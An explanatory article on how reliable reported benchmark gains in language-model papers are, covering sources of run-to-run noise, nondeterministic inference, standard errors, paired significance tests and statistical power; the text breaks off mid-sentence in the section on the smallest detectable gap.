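# How reliable are the benchmark gains reported in language-model papers? Single runs, rounding and highlighted best results

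## What does a number in a results table stand for?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare large language models. These are the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, and they write text one small piece (a token) at a time. A paper on a new way of training or using such a model usually contains a table with a row for each method and a column for each benchmark. The new method's scores tend to be slightly higher than those of its baselines, the existing methods or models it is compared with. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the prevailing attitude as "highest number is best" and says the industry puts the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether chance could have produced the lead.

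A score in a results table depends partly on chance. Training a model twice by the same recipe produces two somewhat different models. A model asked the same question twice may answer correctly only once. Replacing the benchmark's questions with others of the same kind also changes the percentage. How seriously to take a gain of half a point depends on the size of these variations, how the authors rounded their scores, and which results they chose to show. Whether the benchmark tests an ability worth having is a separate question, because even a highly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing.

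### From a training run to a printed score

*Fork Preference Distillation* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a small "student" model to learn from a stronger "teacher". In one experiment, the student starts as an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The student writes solutions to mathematics problems, the teacher rates the tokens in them, and the training program adjusts the student's parameters. This cycle repeats 80 times. The whole process is called a training run, and it produces one model.

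The authors then test the finished model on seven benchmarks. These include MATH500, which has 500 problems, and two yearly sets of 30 questions each from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. An evaluation run is one pass of a finished model through a benchmark.

The next step is grading. For mathematics, a program typically extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. For code, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) ran each program that the model wrote against a handful of automatic checks and counted it as correct if it passed. Either way, each answer gets a 1 or a 0, and the score is the mean, written as a percentage. A model that answers 421 of 500 questions correctly scores 84.2.

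The last column of most tables is an average over benchmarks, usually not weighted by the number of problems in each. In *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) give a 500-problem test the same weight as each of two 30-problem AIME sets, so one AIME question moves the average almost seventeen times as far as one question from the larger test. Song and colleagues also take a plain mean over their seven benchmarks. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) does the same, but sensibly averages the unrounded scores and rounds only at the end.

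### One answer per question, or many

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely one, which researchers call greedy decoding. At higher settings, the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Chen and colleagues show three problems from HumanEval, their 164-problem coding benchmark, which one of their models had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 probability of solving in a single attempt. One attempt at the second problem would score either 1 or 0, and neither score would show that the model solves it about 17% of the time.

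The usual measure is pass@1, the share of questions that a model gets right on a single try. Researchers can estimate it from one answer per question, or they can collect $k$ answers and average:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The benchmark score is the mean of these values over all the questions. The formula comes from DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on a Chinese reasoning model, whose developers drew 64 answers per question on AIME and 16 on a set of mathematics problems. They avoided greedy decoding because, with long answers, it led to more repetition and to scores that varied a good deal between successive versions of the model.

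Readers cannot tell from the 1 in pass@1 how many answers the score is based on. Song and colleagues drew 32 answers to each AIME question and one to each MATH500 question, and reported both results in the same table. Some papers include the number in the name and write avg@32 or Average@32 for the same quantity.

A similar-looking label means something else. Under pass@k with $k$ above 1, a question counts as solved if *any* of $k$ answers is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing a larger number $n$ of answers, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing the chance that a random batch of $k$ contains at least one of them:

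$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. For $k = 1$ this reduces to $c/n$, the plain fraction correct. For larger $k$ the two measures drift far apart. In Chen and Pang's table a small model, before any of their training, scores 36.83 on a 500-problem test by the average of eight answers and 76.67 by the any-of-eight rule. The choice can even change the winner. In one pairing of two versions of their method, the more elaborate version leads by 1.2 points on the first measure (averaged over three benchmarks) and trails by about half a point on the second.

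### What could have come out differently

Suppose a table reports 84.4 for a new method and 84.2 for its baseline, each from one training run. At least three things could have changed those numbers without making either method better or worse.

Training is one source of random variation in a score. A number called the seed determines the many random choices a training program makes, and a different seed gives another equally valid run. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), for instance, the seed set the starting values of some newly added parameters and the order of the training examples, while the data, the settings and the number of steps stayed the same. Any spread between the finished models is then training noise. Results can vary between runs even when a program makes no random choices. *Error bars*, a note for a machine-learning course at the University of Edinburgh, points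 out that parallel hardware can round intermediate results in a different order each time, and that this can have as large an effect as a new random starting point.

Evaluation noise arises after training, when the same model can get a different score each time it is tested on the same problems. It is commonly called *prediction noise*. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini solved 4 of 30 AIME problems (13.3%) in one evaluation and 3 (10.0%) in another, with an identical prompt.

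The remaining source of noise is easy to overlook because rerunning the test doesn't reveal it. The people who built the benchmark chose these 500 questions, but they could have chosen 500 others of the same kind, on which the two models would have done a little better or worse. This is question-sampling noise, which some papers call *data noise*. Miller makes it precise by treating the benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a simple example. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answers, so evaluation noise is zero. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would always produce the same scores, but they are weak evidence that the second model would win on 100 new questions.

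Even when every model is tested on the same benchmark, the choice of questions can matter, depending on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the benchmark's particular questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Readers normally want to know generalized accuracy, since hardly anyone cares about 500 particular algebra problems for their own sake.

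Showing that one model is better than another also doesn't show that the method behind it is better. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) distinguishes between a *learning approach*, which includes the network's design, the training algorithm and the quantity that training tries to minimise, and a *model*, which is one set of parameters produced by that approach. Somebody choosing between two finished models to download has to consider evaluation noise and question-sampling noise, but not how a retrained copy would have turned out. Somebody choosing a learning approach for their own model has to consider that too, because they won't be using the copy that was tested. Reimers and Gurevych compared a learning approach with itself, keeping the code and settings the same and changing only the random numbers. Standard significance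 tests should have given false positives in at most 5% of these comparisons, but they did so far more often.

Papers on new methods make the recipe claim almost by definition. Chen and Pang trained with three seeds and report the mean. Song and colleagues trained each configuration once and report gains of 3.0 and 8.4 points on the seven-benchmark average, with two different teachers. Those gains are sizable, and a large gain can hold up despite a good deal of noise, but with one run per configuration, readers can't tell how much noise there was.

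### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

The first model got half of Wang's 100 questions right, so its results are fifty ones and fifty zeros, with a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation is the typical distance of individual results from their mean. Here every result is exactly 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

The standard error is the typical error of the mean itself, as an estimate of what the model would score on the whole population of such questions. For $n$ independent questions it equals the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$:

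$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. For right-or-wrong questions a shortcut gives the same answer, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with $p$ the fraction correct. With 400 questions the standard deviation would still be 0.5, but the standard error would drop to 2.5 points, because errors in an average partly cancel as results accumulate.

A 95% confidence interval stretches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, in this case from 40.2 to 59.8. The procedure that builds such intervals covers the true value in about 95% of repetitions. The other model's 52 sits comfortably inside. (Strictly, a gap between two scores needs its own standard error, and a paired comparison, which looks at the two models question by question, can make that one smaller.)

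All of this concerns a single trained model. *Error bars* warns that a standard error calculated from the test questions does not show whether the method would work as well if somebody trained the model again. For that, it suggests the standard deviation of scores across several trained models, and it says papers often don't make clear which of these quantities follows the ± sign. Chen and Pang do specify that the figure they report for their three seeds is a standard deviation, not a standard error or a confidence interval.

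The distinction has a practical side, because extra work on one source of noise leaves the others alone. Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each,

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{questions}}$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ how much its answers to the same question vary. Drawing 64 answers instead of one nearly removes the second term and does nothing to the first. Repeated runs on the same questions have the same blind spot, which is why *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), after three runs with nearly identical scores, cautions against using that agreement to judge whether two models differ. Training noise does not appear in the formula at all. As Wang notes, a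 new training seed can move a model's results on many questions together, whereas fresh answers vary independently from question to question. No number of answers from one trained model shows what the next one would do.

### An invented table

The scores in the following table are invented, but the layout is common in language-model papers. Each row shows one model from one training run, and each model answered every question once.

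| Invented scores | Test X (500 questions) | Test Y (30 questions) | Test Z (1,000 questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 84.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 | 61.8 |
| Baseline B | 83.6 | 33.3 | 71.9 | 62.9 |
| New method | 84.4 | 36.7 | 71.6 | 64.2 |

The new method has the highest score on two of the three tests and the highest average. This looks less impressive when the percentages are converted back into counts. On Test X, the new method's model answered 422 questions correctly and baseline A's answered 421. On Test Y, the counts are 11 for the new method, 10 for B and 9 for A. The lead over B is again one question, but here the printed percentages differ by 3.4 points (3.3 before rounding). *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) makes the same observation about the real 30-question AIME set. On Test Z, the new method is three questions behind B.

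The short test, Test Y, has a disproportionate effect on the average, where the new method leads B by 1.3 points. One question on Test Y is worth 3.33 points on that test and a third of that, about 1.1 points, in the average. If the new method's model had answered one fewer Test Y question correctly, its lead over B would have shrunk to less than 0.2 points. Pooling all 1,530 questions, so that each counts equally, gives 1,149 correct answers for the new method and 1,147 for B, or 75.1% against 75.0%.

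An author could still write that the new method beats the stronger baseline by 1.3 points on average. The arithmetic would be right, but the table might not show an advance.

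## How much does a score change when the same model takes the same test again?

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 64 times on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest. Its scores ranged from 20.0 (6 problems solved) to 43.3 (13 solved), with a mean of 31.2 and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If somebody picked two of these runs at random and presented the second as an improved model, it would score at least 10 points higher than the first about one time in six.

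This is close to a worst case because the test is short, the model is small, and each question gets only one answer. Most scores change much less between runs, for reasons that are fairly well understood.

### How one token changes an answer

A language model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it. At a temperature above zero, two answers to the same question match only until the first random draw that comes out differently. After that, the model is continuing two different texts. They may differ only by a synonym, or they may use different methods and reach different final answers.

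In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how early two runs of the same task diverge in coding agents. These are programs in which a language model repeatedly issues commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. With DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for such work, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token. At temperature zero, the median pair diverged at token 56, still near the beginning.

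One of their examples shows how a small difference in wording can change the result. The model Qwen3-32B had to change the part of Django, a Python web framework, that divides long lists into pages. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with a plan to "search for" the relevant code, looked inside one particular file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed the task. The other continued with a plan to "check" the source, looked through the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

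Both runs used temperature zero, so no random draw can have separated them.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the terms. Suppose a machine rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model computes its token probabilities through very long chains of such sums.

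This explains why results *can* differ, but not why the order of addition would change between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, argues that the common explanation is mostly wrong for language models. That explanation is that a graphics chip's many processing units may finish in an unpredictable order. He repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result every time.

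He's explanation for the variation is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The same question can therefore get slightly different token probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed makes the random draws repeatable, but making the numerical results repeatable requires changes to the server's software.

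The differences are tiny and matter mainly where two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two answers to the same question. In one, the model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found significant variation for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and next to none for those close to 0 or 1. In a long chain of reasoning there are many chances for a near-tie to flip, and one flip is enough to change the text that follows.

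To see how often this happens, He asked a model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He then replaced the model's arithmetic routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. Deterministic software was slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the better of two deterministic versions.

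LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of these routines built into SGLang, a program for running language models, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt such routines. A researcher who runs an open model can therefore get the same score twice, but someone who sends questions to a company's server usually can't control what else is in the batch.

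Even so, a score that repeats exactly can still be high by chance. Yuan and colleagues tested models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the 16-bit number format normally used, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 points on AIME 2024 and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. Because the set-up changed, this is not the same as running one test twice, but all 12 set-ups are reasonable choices and a paper normally reports only one. When Sun and colleagues ran the same model 64 times with random sampling, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was 6.6 points, so greedy decoding had not made the score more stable.

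Using 32-bit numbers, which hold more digits, reduced the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups to zero on AIME 2024 and 0.12 points on MATH500, but doubled the memory and time needed. Two non-reasoning models, which write far shorter answers, varied by less than 2 points on AIME even with 16-bit numbers.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the test measures. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Few people would use the model at zero, so even a perfectly stable score there would be of limited interest.

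### Ten runs of the same coding agent

Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent has to resolve a reported problem in a real software project, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. The researchers paired each of three open models with each of two scaffolds (the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the output), and tested each pair at the recommended temperature and at temperature zero. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

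Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Devstral-2, a model with 123 billion parameters, had the widest spread, scoring from 60.6 to 66.6 with one scaffold at temperature zero. The gap between best and worst is a harsh measure because it tends to grow with the number of runs. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points. At a middling standard deviation of 1.5, two single runs of the same agent typically differ by about 2 points, which is as large as many published gains.

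The standard deviation was no lower at temperature zero for any of the six combinations, and it was higher for four. This is decent evidence that temperature zero doesn't reliably reduce variation between runs. The evidence that it increases the variation is weak, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

The individual tasks were much less stable than the totals. DeepSWE-preview with the scaffold called R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt. The share it solved at least once in five attempts was 52.9%, and the share it solved all five times (a measure called pass^5) was only 15.5%. For more than a third of the tasks, then, success depended on which attempt counted. Devstral-2 was steadier with the other scaffold, at 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The total moves far less than this because good luck on one task partly cancels bad luck on another.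 (The paper's introduction puts the largest gap between best and worst case at 24.9 points, but that figure is the largest rise from one attempt to any of five. The full gaps are wider.)

The paper also calculates that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

Agent tests have sources of variation that plain question-and-answer tests lack. For example, a command may time out on one attempt and finish on the next. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, another agent benchmark, changed the limits on time, processing power and memory. It has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and therefore less noise.

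### Why some tests move more than others

The size of evaluation noise depends on how many questions there are and how unsure the model is about each. Suppose the model has a probability $p_i$ of answering question $i$ correctly. A single answer then has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is zero for a question the model always or never gets right, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the odds are even. If the answers are independent, the variance of the score over $n$ questions, with $k$ answers to each, is

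$$\text{evaluation variance} = \frac{1}{k\,n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

and the standard deviation is its square root.

For example, a model might be certain to get each of two-thirds of a test's questions right or certain to get it wrong, and have even odds on each of the rest. If it answers each question once, the standard deviation of its score across repeated runs is 5.3 percentage points on a 30-question test and 1.3 points on a 500-question test.

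In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) collected 50 answers to every question on four benchmarks. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the best and worst single runs were 1.3 points apart on a test with 12,187 questions, 2.3 points apart on one with 1,319, and 5.9 points apart on one with 541. On MuSR, a reasoning test with 756 questions, the gap was 8.3 points. Scores varied more on MuSR than on the shorter 541-question test because the model's chance of answering correctly was far from both 0% and 100% on a larger share of MuSR's questions.

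The same table shows a gap of 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B on the 12,187-question test. That is roughly ten times what the formula predicts from the paper's other figures, so a faulty run or some other error seems more likely than chance.

Scores on larger tests can be stable. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a set of Arabic-centred models, gives results from three runs of each model on each benchmark. In almost 90% of cases, the scores varied by less than a point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 for one model. *VANTAGE-Bench* reran five tasks at temperature zero with a model that reads images, and reports a standard deviation below 0.5 points for each. It is therefore too cautious to assume that every reported score could be off by several points.

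### When a rerun changes the ranking

A point or two of noise matters most when models' scores are close. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems. They posed the problems in English and in Spanish, with and without a request to reason step by step, and ran each of the four settings three times at temperature 0.7. They compared the ranking from each single run with the ranking from all three runs combined.

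In 10 of 12 cases (apparently four settings times three runs), at least one pair of models was in a different order. This count can make the rankings look less stable than they were, because eight models form 28 pairs and one swap between two models with nearly equal scores was enough to count. The large differences held up, and using three runs instead of one did not change which differences were statistically significant.

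A second run removed about 83% of the inversions, and the paper recommends two runs as an affordable default. The 83% is probably too high, because inversions were counted against the three-run ranking, and any two of those runs already make up most of it. A ranking from new runs would have been a harder test.

Going from one run to three reduced the standard error by only about 5%, from 2.88 to 2.73 points. The paper describes the error as shrinking roughly with the square root of the number of runs, but that would have meant a fall of 42%. Most of the error probably came from something the runs had in common, such as the 105 problems.

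Some models also varied more than others. The GPT-4 models in the study changed their answers between runs on about 35% of the problems, while Grok-4, the most accurate model, changed its answers on about 10%. A noise estimate from one model may therefore be badly wrong for another, even on the same test.

### What averaging removes, and what it leaves

In the formula above, the standard deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many answers per question. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model at the start of this section, it falls from 5.9 points with one answer per question to 3.0 with four, 1.5 with 16, 1.0 with 32 and 0.7 with 64.

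An average of 32 answers can still be off by about a point. The first 32 of the 64 runs average 32.3, and the last 32 average 30.1. A table labelled "avg@32" could present this 2.2-point difference as a gain, although both averages come from the same model.

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) found much the same in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. Their method trains a model on the answers it gives most often. To measure the noise, they repeated the whole evaluation on finished models under three sampling seeds, with 32 answers per question. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one of their trained models scored 44.6, 46.5 and 44.2. The standard deviations for three models on this test were between 0.7 and 1.2 points, although three scores give only a rough estimate.

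The authors therefore treat differences of a point or less on a 30-question test as noise. In their main table, three rival methods score 36.7, 36.9 and 37.3 on AIME 2024, which are too close to rank. Training on the unlabelled AIME 2024 problems themselves raised the score by 12 points, far more than this kind of noise can explain.

| Measured by | Test | Questions | Answers averaged per question | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
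|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 1.5B model | AIME 2024 | 30 | 1 | 5.9 |
| *Jais 3* | AA-LCR-Ar | 100 | 1 | 3.1 (mean) |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 30 | 32 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues | AMC 2023 | 83 | 32 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The right number of runs, $k$, depends on the model and the test. Sun and colleagues calculated how many runs are needed to estimate a score to within one point with 90% confidence. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 93 runs and the 7-billion-parameter model needed 116. For their two largest models on GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, 14 runs were enough.

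Averaging only works if the answers are independent. Sun and colleagues also asked each question 16 times with the same seed. For the smallest model, the result stopped changing after the first or second repetition in all 48 trials, so the average of 16 answers contained little more information than one answer. Changing the seed moved the scores a good deal, and with a lucky seed a small model could match or beat a larger one.

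Their baseline may have a milder form of this problem. They repeated the full 64-answer evaluation with identical settings to see how much a score changes by chance. Six of the eight AIME averages agreed to within 0.1 points, although independent averages of this kind would typically differ by about a point. The reruns probably shared some random numbers, which would make the baseline understate chance variation. Some of the smaller effects they count as exceeding the baseline, such as shifts of under 2 points from dividing the model among more chips, may therefore be ordinary noise.

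Scores also depend on the version of the dataset. Several copies of the AIME problems circulate online, and they describe the diagrams differently. Switching between copies changed the 64-answer average by up to 3.9 points, and models usually did better with the full descriptions. On GPQA Diamond, changing the order of the options or the position of the correct one usually shifted scores by more than 5 points. Averaging more answers cannot remove these effects, because they push every run in the same direction. If a new method and its baseline are tested on different copies, the difference between their scores will still include the effect of the copies.

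Averaging over more answers does not remove training noise or question-sampling noise. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that even an unlimited number of answers would leave a standard error of about 6 points on AIME 2024, because the test has only 30 problems.

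## How large must a gap be on a test of a given size?

The shortcut for the standard error of a score follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model gets a fraction $p$ of all questions of some kind right. A 1 then comes up with probability $p$ and lies $1-p$ above the mean, while a 0 comes up with probability $1-p$ and lies $p$ below it. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

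$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct answers to $N$ questions has a variance of $Np(1-p)$. The score is that number divided by $N$, which divides the variance by $N^2$. The square root is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Each score of 1 or 0 depends on which question was sampled and how the model happened to answer it, so the formula covers question-sampling noise and evaluation noise, but not training noise.

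For the new method in the invented table, the standard error is 1.6 points on Test X (84.4% of 500 questions), 8.8 on Test Y (36.7% of 30) and 1.4 on Test Z (71.6% of 1,000).

### Two scores with separate errors

A difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both can be off. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, their variances would add:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

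When two scores are similar, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times the standard error of either score. By the usual convention, a lead is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. The next table applies this threshold to the new method and baseline B.

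| Test | Questions | Lead over B (points) | SE of the new method's score | SE of the difference | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 30 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 12.3 | 24.1 |
| Z | 1,000 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

On Test Y, the new method would have to answer eight more questions correctly than B, but it answered only one more. The 1.3-point lead in the "Average" column has a standard error of 4.2 points. Test Y contains 2% of the questions but contributes 94% of the variance of that average, so adding a short test to an unweighted average can make the comparison less precise.

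### Counting only the disagreements

These thresholds are too strict for most papers, because both models usually answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores drop, and the difference between them changes much less. A paired comparison takes this into account:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(A,B)$, measures how strongly the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If their results are unrelated, it is zero and pairing does not reduce the variance. Miller calls the reduction "free" because it requires no new data, only each model's result on each question.

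Test X shows how this works. The new method got 422 questions right and baseline A got 421. Suppose the results overlapped like this:

| Test X, invented counts | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New method right** | 396 | 26 |
| **New method wrong** | 25 | 53 |

The variances per question are 0.132 and 0.133, and the covariance is 0.081, so the variance of the difference is about 0.102. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the unpaired calculation.

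There is a shortcut. The models disagree on 26 + 25 = 51 questions, and 51 out of 500 is 0.102. The 449 questions on which they agree don't show which model is better. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the disagreements. If $b$ is the number of questions that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

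$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here it is 1/51, or 0.02. With 51 disagreements, the new method would need a lead of about 14 questions, or 2.8 points. There is also an exact version, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as research agents on 413 questions about US law. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 38.5% and the next model, GLM-5.2, scored 31.2%. Of the questions that only one of these two models got right, Claude Sonnet got 57 and GLM got 27. The statistic is therefore 900/84, or 10.7, and a fair coin would give such an uneven split less than twice in a thousand times. The top two models scored 42.9% and 40.0%, and their split was 52 to 39, which gives a statistic of 169/91, or 1.9, below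 the threshold of 3.84. (The printed scores imply a lead of 12 questions, not 13, but the gap is far from significant either way.) Of the twelve gaps between neighbours in the ranking, only two were significant.

Drozdov and colleagues' standard errors include variation between runs, although the researchers caution that their figures leave it out. They ran each model once per question, so each result already reflects the randomness of a single answer. One run isn't enough to tell how much of the error comes from that randomness.

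Pairing helps most when the models are closely related. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon tested whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had damaged it. They note that compressed and original models typically disagree on about 10% of questions. At that rate, and with accuracy around 50%, an unpaired calculation overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. Harmless changes, such as a rerun or a different chip, altered 1.3% to 2.8% of the results but changed the overall score by no more than 0.14 points, and the paired test flagged none of them. The test did flag a compressed 8-billion-parameter model that had lost 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions.

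The paper also reports detecting a loss of 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions, but the evidence for this loss is weaker. It used three versions of the significance test and counted a loss as significant if any version gave a probability below 5%. For this loss, the three probabilities were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%.

### A rule of thumb for published tables

Readers of a paper usually see only the two scores, without the counts of disagreements. Wang therefore measured how large the paired standard error usually is. His all-pairs method takes a benchmark for which many models' answers are available, pairs every model with every other, and calculates the standard error of each difference. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs, the result was much the same for most pairs with similar accuracy:

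$$\text{SE}_{A-B} \approx \text{SE}_A = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Pairing typically cancels the factor of 1.4, so the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one score. On tests X, Y and Z, the lead needed for significance falls to about 3.2, 17 and 2.8 points. The counts from Drozdov and colleagues give paired standard errors of 2.3 and 2.2 points for the two comparisons above, close to the models' own standard errors of 2.3 to 2.4.

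Wang's explanation for the regularity is that, on most benchmarks, a model's chance of answering correctly is close to 0 or 1 for many questions and in between for fewer. If two equally good models each have a probability $u$ of answering a question correctly, they disagree on it with probability $2u(1-u)$. Wang models the spread of $u$ across questions as a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, which makes the average of $2u(1-u)$ exactly $p(1-p)$.

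On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score close to random guessing disagree more often than the rule predicts. Kübler's compressed models disagree with the originals far less often than it predicts, so for them the rule requires a much larger gap than necessary.

### Why repeated answers help more in a comparison

Wang also measured how much of the error in a comparison comes from each source. By the law of total variance, the variance of a difference splits into two parts:

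$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big(\text{E}_\epsilon[A-B]\big)}_{\text{question sampling}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_x\big(\text{Var}_\epsilon[A-B]\big)}_{\text{evaluation noise}}$$

where $x$ stands for the question and $\epsilon$ for the random choices made in answering it. The first part is how much the models' average gap varies from question to question. The second is how much the gap on a given question varies between attempts.

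For a single model's score, the question-sampling error is often large because questions differ a great deal in difficulty. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels most of the effect of difficulty, but not the randomness in the answers, because each model's answers are sampled separately. Wang found that the error from this randomness, the evaluation error, was usually the larger of the two. On MATH500, the question-sampling error was typically less than half the evaluation error. In an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, where both models came from the same starting point, it was about a sixth.

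Averaging several answers per question therefore helps a paired comparison much more than it helps an unpaired one. Wang works this out for HumanEval's 164 questions and two models with about 50% accuracy:

| HumanEval | Standard error of the difference (points) | Gap needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
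| Paired, many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

So, depending on the analysis, the same 164 questions can be enough to support a claim of a 4-point gain or too few to support a claim of a 10-point gain.

The balance between the two parts depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, evaluation noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and question-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Averaging can remove evaluation noise but not question-sampling noise, so it could remove less of the total at the lower temperature.

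Averaging over many answers to each question can also make very small gaps significant. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough answers the difference is significant, although either model would get every question right by taking a majority vote over its answers.

### The smallest gap that a test will reliably find

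A researcher planning a test needs a stricter figure than the threshold for significance. Suppose a new method is truly better by exactly 1.96 standard errors. The measured lead will fall above or below the true one about equally often, so the test will miss the improvement half the time. The chance that a test detects a true difference of a given size is its power, and the usual target is 80%. To reach that, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. For a paired comparison with one answer per question,

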